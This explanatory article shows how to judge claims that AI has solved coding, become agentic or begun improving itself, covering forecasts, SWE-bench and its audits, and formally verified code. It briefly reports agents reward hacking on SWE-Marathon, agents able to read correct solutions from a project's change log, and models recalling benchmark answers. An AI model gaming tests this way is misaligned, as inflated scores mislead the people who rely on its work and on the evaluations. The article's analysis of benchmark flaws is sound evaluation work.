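# Claims that AI has solved code correctness, become agentic or begun to improve itself, and how to judge them

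## Three kinds of milestone claim and what makes one testable

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the researchers and forecasters who follow them, often predict when AI will be able to write correct code, complete long tasks on its own, or improve AI itself. A milestone claim is a statement that AI has reached a named capability of this kind, or will reach it by a given date. These claims are mostly about large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and code and use them to produce more. Some of the claims reach people outside the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included one in its advice to the US government in March 2025. In April, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the near future whose plot depends on another.

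Each of the three abilities has a weak and a strong reading, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI has that ability.

### Weak and strong readings

Code is correct in the weak sense if it passes the tests written for it, and in the strong sense if it meets its full specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) on every input, including those that no test covers. The difference shows up in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described setting AI models to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The models could repeatedly write their own tests and revise the code against them. Greenblatt judged that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One of the resulting programs rivalled an existing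 closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features, and its code was of low quality.

Agency, on the weak reading, means finishing a long task unaided once a person has set it. The strong reading is that the system chooses its own goals. Even very ambitious descriptions of future AI can stop at the weak one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described a system that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and works through them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. Somebody still hands out the tasks. (Greenblatt noticed a further ambiguity here. "Weeks" could mean the time a person would need or the time the AI runs, and since AI often works faster than people, the second would imply much bigger tasks.)

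The gap between the weak and strong readings is widest for self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains both. AI already speeds up AI development at the company, whose engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, the company wrote, "We are not there yet". Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, noted that some observers take AI's growing part in the research pipeline as evidence that full automation is coming. It may be, but showing this requires a further argument about the parts of research that people still do. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still treating the strong version as something to prevent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei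 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted his plan for a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, as a first step towards a speed limit to "prevent full RSI".

### Five terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real problem reports from open-source software and runs tests on its fix.

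A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), by July 2026 the best models had effectively reached the top of the range that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could measure with its software tasks.

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. Greenblatt addressed this worry by pointing out that, for some of the huge software tasks he had seen AI complete, the internet had no results that a model could have learned from.

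An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, using tools to carry out a task. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions. It can change the score a good deal. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) attributes the best result at the time on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside a scaffold that makes several attempts and keeps the best one.

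### Questions to put to a claim

Five questions get most of the way to deciding whether a milestone claim is testable.

1. Which capability is it? "AI can code" might refer to fixing a bug, building a product or deciding what to build.
2. At what threshold? Success half the time is a very different achievement from success 99 times in 100.
3. With how much human help? Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for his software projects, and later had to remind the models to keep going and to clean up their code.
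4. By what date? "Early 2027" could end in April or in June.
5. Who measured it, and could the answer have come out as no? Google DeepMind sets thresholds for automated AI research in advance. As FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, noted in October, the documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model lists them as "not reached".

It also helps to know whether a claim is a forecast, an announcement or a measurement. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives or some earlier sign appears. An announcement is an organisation's own account of what it has done, usually based on data that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code is an example. A measurement comes from a stated procedure that others could in principle repeat.

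A new measurement can make a forecast look too low within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits a recent forecast of the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete half the time. The forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Only weeks after it was made, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from roughly five for its predecessor. The forecaster didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and measurements do have errors too. Forecasters also don't always guess low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median survey forecasts with the actual results and found most of them close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

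### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic announced on its website that it had sent recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. "We expect", it wrote, that powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave such systems four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines;
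- command of every interface open to a person doing digital work;
- the capacity to reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) was more tentative, saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A few paragraphs earlier, though, it stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which runs until January 2029. These are three different forecasts, none with a probability, and "matching a Nobel Prize winner" is not a threshold that can be tested directly.

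Greenblatt set out to repair this in the autumn of 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He asked what an AI of the kind Anthropic described would be able to automate, and came up with three things:

1. AI R&D, meaning the research and engineering that produces new AI models. The AI would carry it forward with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
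2. Remote scientific research and development, for any one company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields.
3. The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, since there might not be enough computing power.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously don't seem capable of any of these at the start of July 2027. That leaves some room for argument if AI manages one and fails at the others, but he treats the automation of AI R&D as the minimum. AI company employees could judge that condition most easily, while outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best model to itself. The prediction gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%, and added that a 50% forecast that fails once is not very embarrassing.

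A test in July 2027 is a long way off, so Greenblatt also used the trajectory in *AI 2027* to work out what the world should look like before then. He judged that AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had put it in June 2025. The scenario reached something like "powerful AI" 27 months later, in September 2027. Anthropic's date left 17 months for the same progress, so each stage had to take about 17/27, or 60%, of its original time. That gives the following schedule, where the speed-up is how much faster AI makes the company's research engineers.

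| Date | Speed-up | Engineering work that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | not stated | virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not stated | virtually all AI R&D |

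Powerful AI follows in March 2027. Greenblatt gave this a chance of around 6%, mainly because it needed progress far above trend. Extrapolating METR's results, he expected AI at the end of 2026 to manage 16-hour benchmark tasks about half the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time, which is far short of automating a profession. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than the work inside a company. He also expected some awkward skills to remain, so AI that can do almost everything in engineering might still be some way from doing all of it.

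He also did not think that partial automation would lead to powerful AI by itself. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because engineering is one input among several. He thought powerful AI could still be one to four years away even after AI had fully automated engineering.

He took one objection more seriously than the others. AI had been doing agentic software work for only about 18 months, so the trend he relied on was short, and someone looking only at the models' progress over that period might reasonably expect the remaining progress to take another 18 months. This made him less certain but did not change his mind.

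Progress since then has fallen between the two positions. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written in the spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x by the time of writing. The Anthropic-style schedule needed 1.8x by March, but his own forecast had been 1.75x by the end of December, so progress was behind the schedule and ahead of his forecast. His speed-up figures are one informed person's estimates, not measurements. He revised his views in the April essay about the large software projects, published by Redwood Research. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times longer than METR's figures implied when the work was easy to check and needed no new ideas, but the true factor looked more like 20. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little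 under 30%.

Anthropic's date has become harder to pin down. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called it likely if the field's scaling laws (the regular improvement in models as computing power increases) continue for "only a year or two longer", which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. Part of his description of powerful AI has already come true, since it includes proving unsolved theorems and an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry by the summer. As of December 2026, the period given in the original forecast has begun, and Greenblatt's cut-off is seven months away.

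### The superhuman coder of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over first coding and then research. The key milestone in the story is a "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic defined in advance with unusual care. A company has one if 5% of its computing budget could run 30 agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A firm with 100 research engineers could then run 3,000 agents, and a job that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent one hour. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, but not deciding which experiments to run.

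That defines the capability and the threshold very well, but it is weaker on who does the measuring, because only the company knows its computing budget and how fast its best engineer works.

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline resembled the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Others on the project expected a superhuman coder later. In April 2025, Lifland's own median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters at FutureSearch arrived at 2033. If March 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, the story's date will be wrong, but most of these forecasts could still be right.

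Lifland and Jurkovic also explained why a high benchmark score would not be enough. They estimated when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, better than about 95% of human attempts, and then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the job. Lifland's median estimates, at the 2024 rate of progress, were 18 months for handling longer tasks and six months for working from a vague description without ready-made tests. They later found a bug in the model's code that had moved its median by about nine months, and they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

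In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, the group compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario, and it estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but acknowledged that some of them described things that were already true in April 2025.

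The 65% depends on averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power and the group did not want those to dominate. Results also differed greatly between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output, fell behind mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting value. METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

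*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Its forecasters later recorded a best actual score of 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, which is about a fifth of the predicted rise. An earlier review by an outside reader, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called the outcome "remarkably close", citing 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for a newer model in September. Developers often publish more than one score for a model, depending on the scaffold and the number of attempts, and the prediction specified neither.

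The group regraded its predictions in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real-world progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done badly.

They had also changed their main milestone to the "Automated Coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This bar is somewhat lower than the superhuman coder, and at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach it in mid-2027.

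These forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. If companies slow down substantially, an Automated Coder that arrives late will not count against the forecasts.

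## SWE-bench and the claim that coding is solved

The dates in *AI 2027* are still ahead, but some people in the industry already say AI has solved coding. In February 2026 Lenny's Newsletter released a podcast episode, *Head of Claude Code*, with the subtitle "What happens after coding is solved". The guest was Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny's own claim was narrower. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on the episode, quotes him as calling coding "largely solved, at least for the kind of programming that I do".

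A few months later, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said that people quoted such remarks out of context, without the second half. He said he works on small, fairly new codebases, and that the models still make mistakes on the huge, complicated ones that some Anthropic customers have, including NASA. He added that typing code used to take up only about half of his day.

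Cherny also still checks what the AI writes. Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported that Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 but did not think anyone could be "totally hands-off" yet, especially with a program that many people run. With its qualifications, the claim is that AI can write all the code for a small, recent codebase while an expert reviews it.

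Amodei went further at Davos in January 2026, predicting that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Fortune (2026). That period ends in January 2027. The essay *November Inflection* (2026) dates the big change to November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. Its author, a programmer with almost four decades of experience, stopped writing code by hand around that time.

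These claims are all predictions or people's accounts of their own work. For measurement, the industry has relied heavily on SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering). In June 2026, Anthropic presented evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, including that models had gone from scores in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

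Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A user who finds a bug in one of these projects files a report, called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code with and without the fix, and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. Each works like this:

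1. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines.
2. It also receives the text of the issue, but not the human fix or the tests that will decide the result.
3. It writes a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.
4. The evaluators apply the patch and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests worked before and must still work, to show that the patch has not broken something else.
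5. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

In one task, from the algebra library SymPy, a user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer. This is a sensible test, but a patch that fixed the reported case and left the function crashing on a similar one could also pass if no other test covered it. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so about 60% have only one. Passing therefore shows correctness only in the weak sense, because showing it for every input takes a proof.

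### The Verified subset

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own safety evaluations, but found that some of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the corrected program has to give a warning with the exact wording the test expects. That wording came from a discussion among the project's developers that isn't shown to the model.

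To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, as its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an issue description too vague to work from, and tests that would fail valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated either fault 2 or higher. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process eliminated 68.3% in total. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many of the long ones as it could and drew the rest at random to make a set of 500.

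Most of the tasks are short. The developers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

The screening was also uneven. The developers rated every task for tests that reject correct solutions, but they had only a free-text box for reporting tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

### From 2% to 95%

The table below combines results from Jimenez and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 announcement, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The June 2026 results come from R&D World (2026), which collected figures Anthropic had published.

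| Date | System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | full SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | best agent at the time | full SWE-bench | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | best model at the time | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | best model at the time | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% |

Not all of this rise comes from better models. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and double that on the Verified tasks. On an easier subset called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, the software around the model.

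Claude 2 was not working as an agent. A search program picked the files it read, and at one of the settings the researchers tried, the program found none of the right files in almost half of the tasks. When they gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. The comparison is fairer from August 2024 onwards, because the 500 tasks stay the same and GPT-4o's 33.2% was already its best result from several scaffolds.

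### Correct fixes that fail and wrong fixes that pass

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. Progress had slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. About a third of the 138 had tests that were too narrow because they required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One test for the code-checking tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails with an import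 error. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate bugs and its tests covered all three, but the task description included only the last.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at only 5–10%, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

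If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which is about 60 tasks more. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic, since they judged some of the tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, and a strong model may be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done. Or the model may have seen the answers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

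OpenAI's method was also bad at finding the opposite fault, tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass them. Models tend to solve tasks with lax tests, so such tasks would rarely have been among the 138 that o3 kept failing. The audit gives a reason why Verified scores might be too low, but it provides little evidence of how many passes were undeserved.

### Contamination

The projects in SWE-bench are popular, and their code and bug fixes are public, so any large model has likely trained on them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how models performed on tasks from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models, but the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could not have detected much.

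OpenAI's evidence from 2026 is more direct. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as needed, while another AI model judged how much the answers revealed. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the task's description and the correct patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 could see the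 solutions while it asked the questions and so could have leaked them, so OpenAI had a further AI judge check the strongest cases for leaks.

This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it gives no corrected score. A rise from 81% to 95% might therefore reflect better programming, better recall of the tasks, or both, which is a good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare top models. It's a weaker reason to doubt the earlier gains, since some of the huge tasks Greenblatt saw AI complete were free of contamination.

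### Would the maintainers merge it?

Another way to check a pass is to have the project's maintainers review the code. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. For each one, they either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

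Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also included 47 of the original human fixes without identifying them. The projects had merged all 47, but the reviewers would now merge only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as equivalent to 100%, so a model that scored 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code or did not properly fix the reported problem, which is direct evidence that a wrong fix can pass the tests.

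The gap appeared in all three projects, but it was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18). Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that person's strictness. METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable. The results were similar when METR counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success.

METR found some sign that the gap was growing. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. But when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the noise.

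### From a score to an estimate

METR's figures make it possible to turn a benchmark score into a rough number of acceptable changes. The average gap between tests and maintainers was 34.9 points before the adjustment for human changes and 24.2 points after it. Let *G* be the models' average score on the tests and *M* the average percentage that the maintainers would merge. Then

*G* − *M* = 34.9

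*G* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives *M* ≈ 22.7 and *G* ≈ 57.6. So the maintainers would merge 22.7/57.6, or 39.4%, of the changes that pass the tests, and reject about 61%. But they also reject some human changes. Dividing by 0.68 to adjust for this gives about 58% accepted and 42% rejected, which METR's summary rounds to half.

Now take a model that scores 60%, and give it 100 issues:

- 60 of its changes pass the tests.
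- The maintainers would merge about 24 of them as they stand (60 × 0.394).
- On the scale where the original human fixes get full marks, that counts as about 35 (60 × 0.58).

Applying the same calculation to Mythos 5's 95.5% gives 38 changes, or 55 on the adjusted scale. Both numbers are probably too low, because the rejection rates come from models that were already old by June 2026, and newer ones may well write better code. Anthropic says many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree.

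The calculation also assumes that the maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. METR checked this on a small sample, and only one issue in 27 had a valid change that failed the tests. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long list of unfair tests, unless the models in METR's study mostly failed because their changes were wrong, as weaker models would.

### Human code has to pass tests too

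An obvious reply is that people judge human code by tests too. Nobody shows that an ordinary program is right on every input before releasing it. A team runs the tests, a colleague reads the change, and they find the remaining bugs later.

METR's baseline lends the reply some support, because the reviewers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted. Anthropic found something similar about its own engineers when it ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code. It estimated that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

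METR's study also compared agents with human programmers on unequal terms. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. METR acknowledges this and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. It does not claim that the models could not write code that maintainers would accept.

Human code in the projects SWE-bench draws on had to pass review as well as tests, but SWE-bench checks only whether code passes the tests. These tests are also unusually weak for judging AI-written code, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, which they or a colleague could also read, not to catch every wrong solution that someone else might submit.

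AI may be more prone than people to produce code that passes tests but is otherwise poor. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributed the models' success on large, easily checked projects partly to companies' ability to train them on such work and partly to the models' ability to revise a program against tests for as long as it takes. Both optimize for what the tests measure, and the code in his own projects was still of low quality. Some agents also cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, reports reward hacking in 13.8% of runs, meaning that the agent tried to get a high score by exploiting the scoring rule or the test environment instead of doing the task as intended.

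### Harder benchmarks

When OpenAI stopped using the Verified set, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, a successor from the company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had noticed that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks needed a change of only one or two lines, so they left out small edits. The reference solutions in *SWE-Bench Pro* average 107 lines across four files, and the tasks come from 41 projects in several programming languages. People also wrote detailed requirements for each task, including the names of any functions the tests require, to avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

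Deng and colleagues used two methods to limit contamination. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. They took another 276 tasks from private code bought from startups. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial codebases, though contamination of the public tasks would also raise the public score.

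By June 2026, R&D World's table listed Mythos 5 at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the company's February recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the OpenAI report to 8 July. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249.

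This time the auditors looked for tests that were too lax. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes would help explain how.

Agents could also find the answers in the test environment. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific AI model, ran SWE-bench Pro that summer with the official set-up altered so that agents could not read the correct solution in the project's log of past changes. Scores with and without that alteration are not strictly comparable.

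The best models score much lower on newer benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, got 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder. In June, the top agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, where an average attempt uses 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Results from the autumn also show that a model that is strong overall is not always strong at programming. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score on Epoch AI's combined index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part. The scores are relative, so they rank the models but don't measure how much of the work either can do. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields in *Evaluating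 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but still called it bad at software engineering.

The benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) is probably the closest to the large company codebases that Cherny left out of his claim. Its tasks come from private code that companies use in production, and involve work such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. The best agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. However, there are only ten tasks, so reliably solving one more or one fewer would change that score by ten points.

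## Programs that come with a proof of correctness

Tests can miss a bug for decades. The Shellshock security hole went undetected for 25 years in Bash, a widely used command program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for formal verification. Someone writes a specification, someone else or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a program called a proof checker verifies the proof. If the proof passes, the code is proven correct, as long as the specification accurately describes what the program should do.

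### The sorting example

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers. Here is an attempt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The first two lines are the specification. The program takes a list *a* and returns a list *b*, and if position *i* comes before position *j* in *b*, the number at *i* is no larger than the number at *j*. The code is the line between the braces, which returns an empty list whatever the input. Dafny accepts this program as correct, in three steps:

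1. It turns the code and the specification into one logical formula: if *b* is empty, then *b* is in order.
2. It hands the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the formula false.
3. Such values would have to include two positions with 0 ≤ *i* < *j* < 0. There are none, so the formula holds for every input.

Nothing is wrong with the proof. The trouble is that the specification never connects the output to the input. One more line repairs it:

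```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which items a list contains and how many times each occurs, so *b* must now be a rearrangement of *a*. The program that returns an empty list fails on [3, 1, 2]. The first line is still necessary, because a program could satisfy the second by returning its input unchanged. Writing "set" instead of "multiset" would let a program turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2].

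A real sorting program has a loop, and for the solver to check it, the program's author has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Take a program that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the front. Its invariant is that after *k* passes, the first *k* numbers are in order, none of them is larger than any later number, and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the input. This holds at *k* = 0, each pass preserves it, and when *k* reaches the length of the list, it implies both lines of the specification. Bursuc and colleagues found that AI models write the code easily but have more trouble with the invariants.

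Verus verifies Rust programs in roughly the way Dafny verifies programs written in its own language. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user builds the proof in explicit steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one. This usually takes more work, but it avoids relying on an SMT solver, a large program that may have bugs of its own.

### Benchmarks of verified code

Bursuc and colleagues define vericoding as having AI write both the code and its proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications, most of which passed their quality checks. They gave nine ordinary models from 2025 about five attempts at each task and showed them the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

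| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,330 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's headline figures are those in the last column, which overstate what any one model achieved. The same is true of its figure for progress on DafnyBench, an older test in which the model gets finished code and only has to add the proof. The paper describes a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the 68% is one model's score and the 96% combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89%.

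The tasks are small, typically under 100 lines of code, and some have the empty-list problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in about a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had proved something other than the intended property.

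Two smaller Lean benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) with 189 tasks and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) with 161, also require the model to write the specification. In CLEVER, that specification must match one the model can't see. Even with the specification supplied, the nine models together solved only 25% of the VERINA tasks and 8% of the CLEVER ones. A later audit of CLEVER, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), lists newer results for the proof step alone. Given code that people had already checked, a specialised system called Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54.0% of the correctness proofs, while general reasoning models completed at most 23.6%. The audit also fixed mistakes in the benchmark.

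*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests whole projects rather than single functions. It contains 43 real software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes to write a project's code and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

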